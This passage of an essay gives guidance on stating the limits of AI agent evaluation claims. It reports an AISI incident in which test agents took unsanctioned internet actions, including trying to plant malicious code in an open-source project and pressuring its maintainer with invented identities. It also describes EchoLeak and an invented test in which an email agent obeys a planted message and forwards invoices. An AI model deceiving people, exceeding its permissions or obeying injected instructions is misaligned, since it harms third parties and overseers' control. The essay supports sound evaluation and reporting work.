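### The 122 runs at AISI

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in the same month, with a different outcome. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

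In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI reports that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances but that its investigation has found no resulting harm.

Of the six steps, the failure occurred, its trigger was present, and it got past the remaining technical safeguards before people stopped it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' filters switched off, and the agents had no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in some correctly set up runs too. AISI writes that in several cases harm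 was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

By a rough calculation, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 21% of its runs (nine of 43) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3% (one of 35). But the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. One agent also took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. It also can't be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

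The two incidents show why the later steps need their own evidence. In both, agents under test targeted real people or companies with some safeguards turned off. One ended with unauthorized access to a private file and the other with a rejected code change. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the share of runs that went wrong.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

Some readers will object that requiring all this evidence delays action, and they are right about the danger. If a firm waits for mail logs, incident reports and a named victim before it takes a failure seriously, it will have the evidence only after somebody has been harmed. With agents the wait could be long, because the victims may never find out what happened. The software figures support this concern, since attackers start using some vulnerabilities within a month of publication.

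A firm can decide to fix a flaw because the failure is possible and would be serious, but a claim that the flaw has harmed people, or is harming them, requires evidence of that harm.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email that made the assistant leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 and fixed it on its own servers, although it said that it knew of no affected customers. The flaw was severe even without known victims, but it is not evidence that anyone stole data.

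AISI drew the same distinction after its own incident. It found no resulting harm, but it is tightening internet access and introducing live monitoring. Its reason is that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, and "that alone warrants attention".

In the invented example, the firm can sometimes decide without field evidence. A filter that would stop every invoice failure is worth buying at either exposure if it costs 1,000 dollars per million sessions, because the expected loss is at least 4,800 dollars. If it costs a million dollars, it isn't worth buying for this failure alone at either exposure. The firm needs to know its exposure before deciding only if the price is between 4,800 and 480,000 dollars.

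Some repairs are even easier to judge because their percentage benefit doesn't depend on the amount of exposure. If every invented agent that now sends email freely had to ask for approval, and its failure rate fell from 30% to 3%, failures across the market would drop from 4.8% to 2.1% of exposed sessions. That would cut the expected loss by 56%, as long as exposure doesn't differ between types of agent and the approvals don't change the share of failures that people reverse. The firms would still have to count the time people spend approving emails.

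Possibility and severity help less when a firm has to choose among repairs. VulnCheck's ratio implies that about 35,000 software vulnerabilities came out in six months, and a security team that treated every serious one as an emergency would have no way to rank them. Evidence of exploitation helps with ranking, but it shouldn't be the only criterion. According to Cyentia, organisations can typically fix about ten times as many vulnerabilities as keeping up with CISA's list requires, so most of their capacity is available for flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

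Careful wording probably does lose some repairs their funding, because managers respond to harm and ignore possibilities. EchoLeak had a critical score and AISI's agents had approached real people, and a laboratory result with neither may well get low priority. Testers can still make a strong case without inventing victims. In the hypothetical firm, they could write that the agent forwarded invoices to an outside address in 30 of 100 test runs, that the deployed version has the same permission to send, and that nobody has yet checked the mail logs for such messages. That gives a manager reason to remove the permission today and ask for the logs.

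## Writing the report so that each claim carries its limits

Many people who repeat a test result have seen only the title, the abstract, a chart or a press release. They won't see a limit that appears only on page 14. An evaluation report therefore needs to state the limits of each claim in every sentence that makes it.

### Auditing the claims

One way to do this is a claim audit. Before publication, a colleague goes through the title, abstract, figure captions, conclusion and press text and copies out every sentence that reports a result. For each sentence, the colleague notes which of the four claims it makes, which population readers will take it to cover, and which evidence supports it. If the evidence doesn't cover that population, the authors narrow the sentence or collect more evidence. The colleague should be someone who didn't run the tests, because authors tend to fill in missing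 conditions from memory. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives policymakers a framework with the same purpose, mainly for claims about model capabilities.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) is a good paper to practice auditing. It tested NeuroSploit, a harness that helps models break into networks, so the agent here is the attacker. The targets ran Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and access. All the tests took place in Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network of five virtual machines. The paper's title names GOAD and the abstract calls it "deliberately vulnerable", so a careful reader of the abstract should not mistake it for a company's network. An audit would still change how the abstract states two of its main results.

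| Result in the abstract | Population a reader will assume | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the harness, models cover 96–100% of the attack techniques | The techniques planted in GOAD | Nine models, three runs each | None |
| Without it, they cover 21–54% | The same nine models | Runs without the harness for three Claude Opus models | Name the three models, or run the other six |
| The harness does much better "for enterprise AD penetration testing" | Company networks | GOAD only | Name GOAD, or test company networks with permission |

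Results from GOAD may not hold in company networks because some of the paper's measures depend on the planted weaknesses. Coverage is the share of existing weaknesses that a tool finds, and in a real network nobody knows how many exist. Precision, the share of reported weaknesses that are real, was 90% to 97% with the harness, but it would probably be lower in a network with fewer weaknesses. Suppose a tool finds 48 real weaknesses in a practice network and raises three false alarms, for a precision of 94%. If it then finds the only two weaknesses in a well-kept company network and again raises three false alarms, its precision is 40%.

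Narrowing a claim takes minutes, while collecting the evidence for the broader one may take months. That work is worthwhile if someone's decision depends on the broader claim. For example, a company that wants to use NeuroSploit on its own network needs results from similar networks, but a researcher who only wants to show that a harness can change a model's results already has enough evidence.

Certain words should be checked in any audit. A plural without a number, as in "agents leak private data", covers every agent. "Will" turns a test result into a forecast. "Up to" gives only the worst result, so the reader also needs the range. "Realistic" and "widespread" sound like measurements, so the authors should be able to say what they measured.

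Captions also need to state the limits of a claim because charts often circulate without the paper. A caption such as "five of the 16 models, 100 runs of one scenario each" might have prevented the claim that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of all the models in the blackmail study.

### The invoice result, overstated and supported

Here are the four claims about the invented invoice agent again, each in an overstated and a supported version.

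| Claim | Overstated | Supported by the invented tests |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Email agents are defenceless against planted messages. | An email agent running model A, which could send email without approval, forwarded an invoice in 30 of 100 test runs because a planted message told it to. All 30 failures came from four of the ten tasks. |
| Prevalence | Email agents forward invoices to attackers 30% of the time. | The test does not show how often email agents in use forward invoices, because the testers planted a message in every mailbox. |
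| Comparison | Model A is more vulnerable than model B. | On these ten tasks, the agent failed in 30 of 100 runs with model A and 18 of 100 with model B. Across similar jobs, the gap could be anything from 18 points in model A's favour to 42 points in model B's. |
| Production impact | Firms that use model A will lose money to invoice fraud. | No firm lost money in the test. A firm whose agent can send email without approval could lose money this way, but nobody has checked the mail logs for such messages. |

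The supported version of the existence claim is longer than the overstated one but more useful. A firm can learn from it what to look for in its own settings (permission to send without approval), and other testers can learn what to repeat.

The only supported statement about prevalence is that the test did not measure it. Authors who want to offer a number can do so if they put the assumptions in the same sentence: "If one session in 10,000 contained such a message and the market had the mix of agents assumed here, about five sessions in a million would end with a forwarded invoice." Placing the assumptions at the start makes them harder to cut when somebody quotes the figure.

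A title is too short to include every limit, so it should state the best-supported claim, which is usually that the vulnerability exists. "An email agent forwarded invoices to a stranger in a simulated office" is short and accurate, and it would still interest a finance director.

### What to record

Writers can word their claims carefully only if the testers kept the details. The table lists the fields that a report on an agent's failures should fill in, and most reports could fit them on one page.

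| Field | What to write | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | The exact version and the dates of the runs | The result also holds for the developer's next model |
| Harness | Its name and version, the full instructions and the order of the tools | The model alone produced the result |
| Permissions | What the agent could read, send, change or delete, and which defaults the testers changed | Everybody's agent could do the same damage |
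| Safeguards | Which filters and approvals were active for each model | A gap between two products is a gap between two models |
| Threat model | What the attacker wanted, knew and controlled, and how many tries they had | A rate for old attacks holds against somebody who studies the agent |
| Task selection | Who wrote or chose the tasks, and how | The tasks are a sample of ordinary work |
| Attempts | The number of different tasks and the number of runs of each | A hundred runs of ten tasks are a hundred independent tests |
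| Denominator | What counts as one attempt and what counts as a success | Two attack success rates measure the same thing |
| Judge error | False alarms and missed failures in the runs that a person checked | Every recorded failure happened, and no others did |
| Failed runs | Crashes, rejected requests and runs in which the agent never met the attack | An agent that did nothing resisted the attack |
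| Uncertainty | An interval, and whether it covers these tasks or similar ones | A small gap between two models is real |
| Not tested | The systems, attacks and steps towards harm that the test left out | The system is safe wherever the report is silent |

The harness field includes the full instructions because small differences in them may matter. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten coding problems under two agent names, changing only the name in the instructions. The model scored 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other. That gap amounts to about two of the ten problems, so it is weak evidence about names in general. It is still a good reason to print the instructions, since a summary would probably have left the name out. The order of the tools belongs in the field too, because many verdicts changed with it in Bounite and Iklassov's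 experiments.

The same paper shows how using the wrong count can make a poor result look nearly perfect. Programmers often estimate the chance that at least one of five attempts at a task will succeed. The formula should use the number of independent attempts, but Jiang and colleagues describe software that instead uses the number of unit tests (small checks on the finished program). An agent that makes one attempt and passes four of ten checks then scores 0.976, and one that passes two of five scores 1.000. Both passed 40% of the checks, and neither produced a working program. Jiang and colleagues attribute this mistake to current benchmark software in general, but they demonstrate it only on synthetic data from their own benchmark.

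An agent also attempted five real bug fixes. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully fixed only one of the five bugs. An author could truthfully report 80% or 20%, so the reader needs the denominator to know whether the figure refers to tests passed or bugs fully fixed.

Shahriar and colleagues found that 66 of 86 papers on threats to agents report an attack success rate (ASR) as their main result, and that the denominators often differ or are missing. They advise authors to state the denominator and the condition for success. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, recommends putting the unit in the name, as in "per-message ASR" or "per-run ASR". This is easy to do, and unlike a footnote, the unit stays with the number when someone copies it into a table. The survey also recommends reporting separately how well the agent did its ordinary work.

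In their study of web agents, Malla and Siby sensibly label a run inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no warning. They also report two success rates for attacks that steal data. The strict rate counts only full leaks, and the inclusive rate adds partial ones. Reporting both lets readers use the rate that suits their site, since a bank and a recipe site may reasonably care about different ones.

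The "not tested" field is the easiest to fill with platitudes, such as "Other models may behave differently," which is true of every test. A more useful entry for the invented agent might read: "We did not test an attacker who could send follow-up messages, did not test the read-only version, and did not check whether the firm's mail server would have blocked the address." A reader might otherwise assume the testers had covered these cases, and each could be tested in a further experiment.

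### What existing guidance requires

Several public bodies have published guidance on AI evaluations, but none of the documents discussed here covers all four claims.

NIST's AI 800-2 is the closest thing to a general standard for reports. NIST announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as an initial public draft, with comments open until 31 March, and doesn't appear to have issued a final version. Anyone citing it should therefore call it a draft, and should not write that their report "complies" with it, because the practices are voluntary and unfinished. CAISI, the centre that wrote it, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so newer documents may carry that name. One of them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a draft that NIST opened for comment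 in November.

The last part of AI 800-2, on analysis and reporting, recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and make qualified claims. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid generalising beyond a benchmark's intended scope. The draft also recommends that they "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". For the invented agent, the item-level results would be the failure counts for each of the ten tasks. Readers can calculate the interval of 0% to 60% from these counts, but not from the total of 30 alone.

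That last quotation comes from Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The university's researchers evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They ask NIST to go further and have reports include the variation between runs of the same task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. They also want each claim to include whether a person will check the agent's work, because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough as an assistant but not on its own.

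These are sensible additions for agents, but one of them needs care in a report on vulnerabilities. The Princeton researchers rightly warn against treating a single successful run as proof of reliable capability, but one confirmed failure is still enough to show that a vulnerability exists.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published guidance on an earlier stage of the work. It asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, partly because a precise definition "bounds the scope of the claims that can be made from the results", and to name anything the definition leaves out. An author who has done this can copy much of the "not tested" field from the test plan. The guidance doesn't cover attack tests or how to interpret results.

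The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It defines external validity as "whether results obtained under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions". Few laboratory studies of agents could demonstrate that. A test in an invented mailbox can imitate real conditions, but showing that its results generalise requires comparing them with results from real use, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for ChatGPT. A report that makes a prevalence claim relies on external validity in this sense, so it should cite such a comparison or state that there isn't one. This doesn't apply to a report that makes only an existence claim about a named test setup.

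In 2025, Shayne Longpre and co-authors called for standard reports of flaws that outsiders find in AI systems, similar to the reports that security researchers send to software companies. This format suits an existence claim, since the developer needs to know which version failed and how to reproduce the failure. These reports would not give a failure rate, because they, like the public user reports of coding failures, would not include the total number of uses.

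Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), addresses production impact. It describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments of the real-world impact and outcomes of AI systems to fit their own objectives. It should help a firm that runs an agent more than an outside laboratory, because the firm has the logs and accounts. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026, so the draft may still change.

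### Examples of well-stated limits

A good statement of a limit names the inference that fails and explains why. Yang and Hu (2026) do this in *The Agent in the Middle*, a study of attacks on web services. In their tests, a malicious user asks an ordinary AI agent to exploit a known flaw in a website, such as a shop's failure to check that goods were returned before it pays a refund. The agent reaches the site through an interface made for agents. Of 44 known vulnerabilities, 40 (91%) remained exploitable through the main version of this interface.

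A careless reader could take this to mean that 91% of web vulnerabilities can be exploited through AI agents. Yang and Hu write that their benchmark "does not estimate their prevalence across deployed Web services". They add that the 91% is not an estimate for deployed services either, because they built the interfaces themselves. To show how much the interface design matters, they tested two other designs and report the whole range, from 39% to 95%. The range is more convincing than a warning that results may vary, because it shows how much they varied.

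Yang and Hu also conclude that their observations do not establish "a reliable security ranking" of the three commercial agents they tested, which differed by at most two vulnerabilities out of 44. Grok Build carried out slightly fewer attacks than the others because some of its calls were malformed or abandoned, and it also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

Yang and Hu's main finding, that the interface mattered more than the agent, should be stated with the qualifier "in the tested configurations". The interface that let through the fewest attacks was an extreme choice, since it supported only 23 of 50 legitimate tasks, whereas the three agents were all current commercial products. Including a weaker agent might have widened the gap between agents. On the tasks that all three interfaces supported, the interfaces let through 16, 15 and 9 of 17 attacks, a smaller difference that still supports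 the conclusion. The abstract would also be safer with "40 of 44 known vulnerabilities" instead of "91% of vulnerabilities", because the count includes the denominator.

*PocketAgents* (2026), a paper on agents that defend computer systems, is even more direct about the limits of its small experiment, which had three runs per configuration within one family of attack scenarios. The paper states that the counts describe run-to-run behaviour, "not an attack distribution", and do not support confidence intervals. Each agent had only one fixed prompt, which may have suited some models better than others, so the paper leaves the ranking of models to a separate benchmark. Stating these limits is useful because most readers wouldn't try to work them out from the methods section.

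Authors can also publish several numbers instead of choosing one. METR published three values for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most people who quote a time horizon want one figure, and publishing three makes it difficult to repeat any one without asking why they differ.

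### Objections to caveats

The most practical objection to stating each claim's limits is that nobody reads caveats. Coverage of the blackmail study partly supports this, since several articles quoted the researchers' caveats at length under headlines that left them out. If headlines are misleading even when the journalist has read the limits, careful wording may seem like wasted effort.

Health research offers better and more encouraging evidence on this. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the scientific papers behind them and the news stories that followed. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the universities' own text, which they could have changed. The study was observational, so it can't prove that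 more careful releases produce more careful news, and journalists may treat AI differently from health. But it suggests that the press text, which authors often leave to somebody else, is the most important part of a claim audit.

The objection also applies mainly to caveats that stand apart from the claim. A journalist can drop a paragraph about limits without noticing that the meaning has changed, but it takes more effort to drop "in 30 of 100 test runs" from a sentence whose main verb is "forwarded". Some journalists will do it anyway, but the authors can then at least point to the sentence and ask for a correction.

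A limitations section can make a report worse when authors use it to excuse overly strong claims in the abstract. Some write that agents fail "in realistic deployment settings", add a paragraph on page 14 about unusual permissions, and refer critics to that paragraph. Adding more limitations would only give them more excuses. It is better to check, for each limitation, whether knowing it would change how a reader understands any sentence in the abstract. If it would, the authors should change that sentence. If no sentence in the report depends on the limitation, it is probably boilerplate, and they can delete it.

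I expect security researchers to raise a harder objection, that a report full of qualifications can make a dangerous flaw look harmless. A manager who reads that nobody measured the prevalence, that the ranking isn't reliable and that no firm lost money may reasonably conclude that there is nothing to do.

Narrowing a claim is different from hedging it. "Email agents may potentially be susceptible to forwarding certain documents under some conditions" is hedged but still vague. "The agent sent a customer's invoice to a stranger in 30 of 100 test runs" is narrow, unhedged and more alarming. Authors should save words like "may" for things they don't know, and state directly what they saw the agent do.

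Report writers should also make clear that "not measured" doesn't mean "rare", since the true frequency could be higher or lower than readers expect. They can also name the action that the vulnerability's existence alone justifies, such as removing the agent's permission to send without approval.

A report with narrower claims will sometimes get less attention than one with broader claims, and the flaw it describes may take longer to get fixed. Authors have to weigh that against the risk that a firm will look for the losses an overstated report predicted, find none, and distrust the next report.

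### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer with little time can start with these questions.

- Does each result in the title, abstract, captions and press text name the system and the test behind it?
- Can a reader find the numerator, the denominator and the number of different tasks for every percentage?
- If the report calls a failure common or widespread, what population did the authors sample?
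- If it ranks models, did they face the same tasks, harness and safeguards, and attackers with the same budget?
- Does the interval treat repeated runs of one task as independent evidence?
- Who checked the judge, and how did the authors count runs that crashed or never met the attack?
- If the report mentions harm, who lost something, and who confirmed the loss?
- Does any limitation contradict a sentence in the abstract?
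- Does the report state plainly what failed and how serious it could be?
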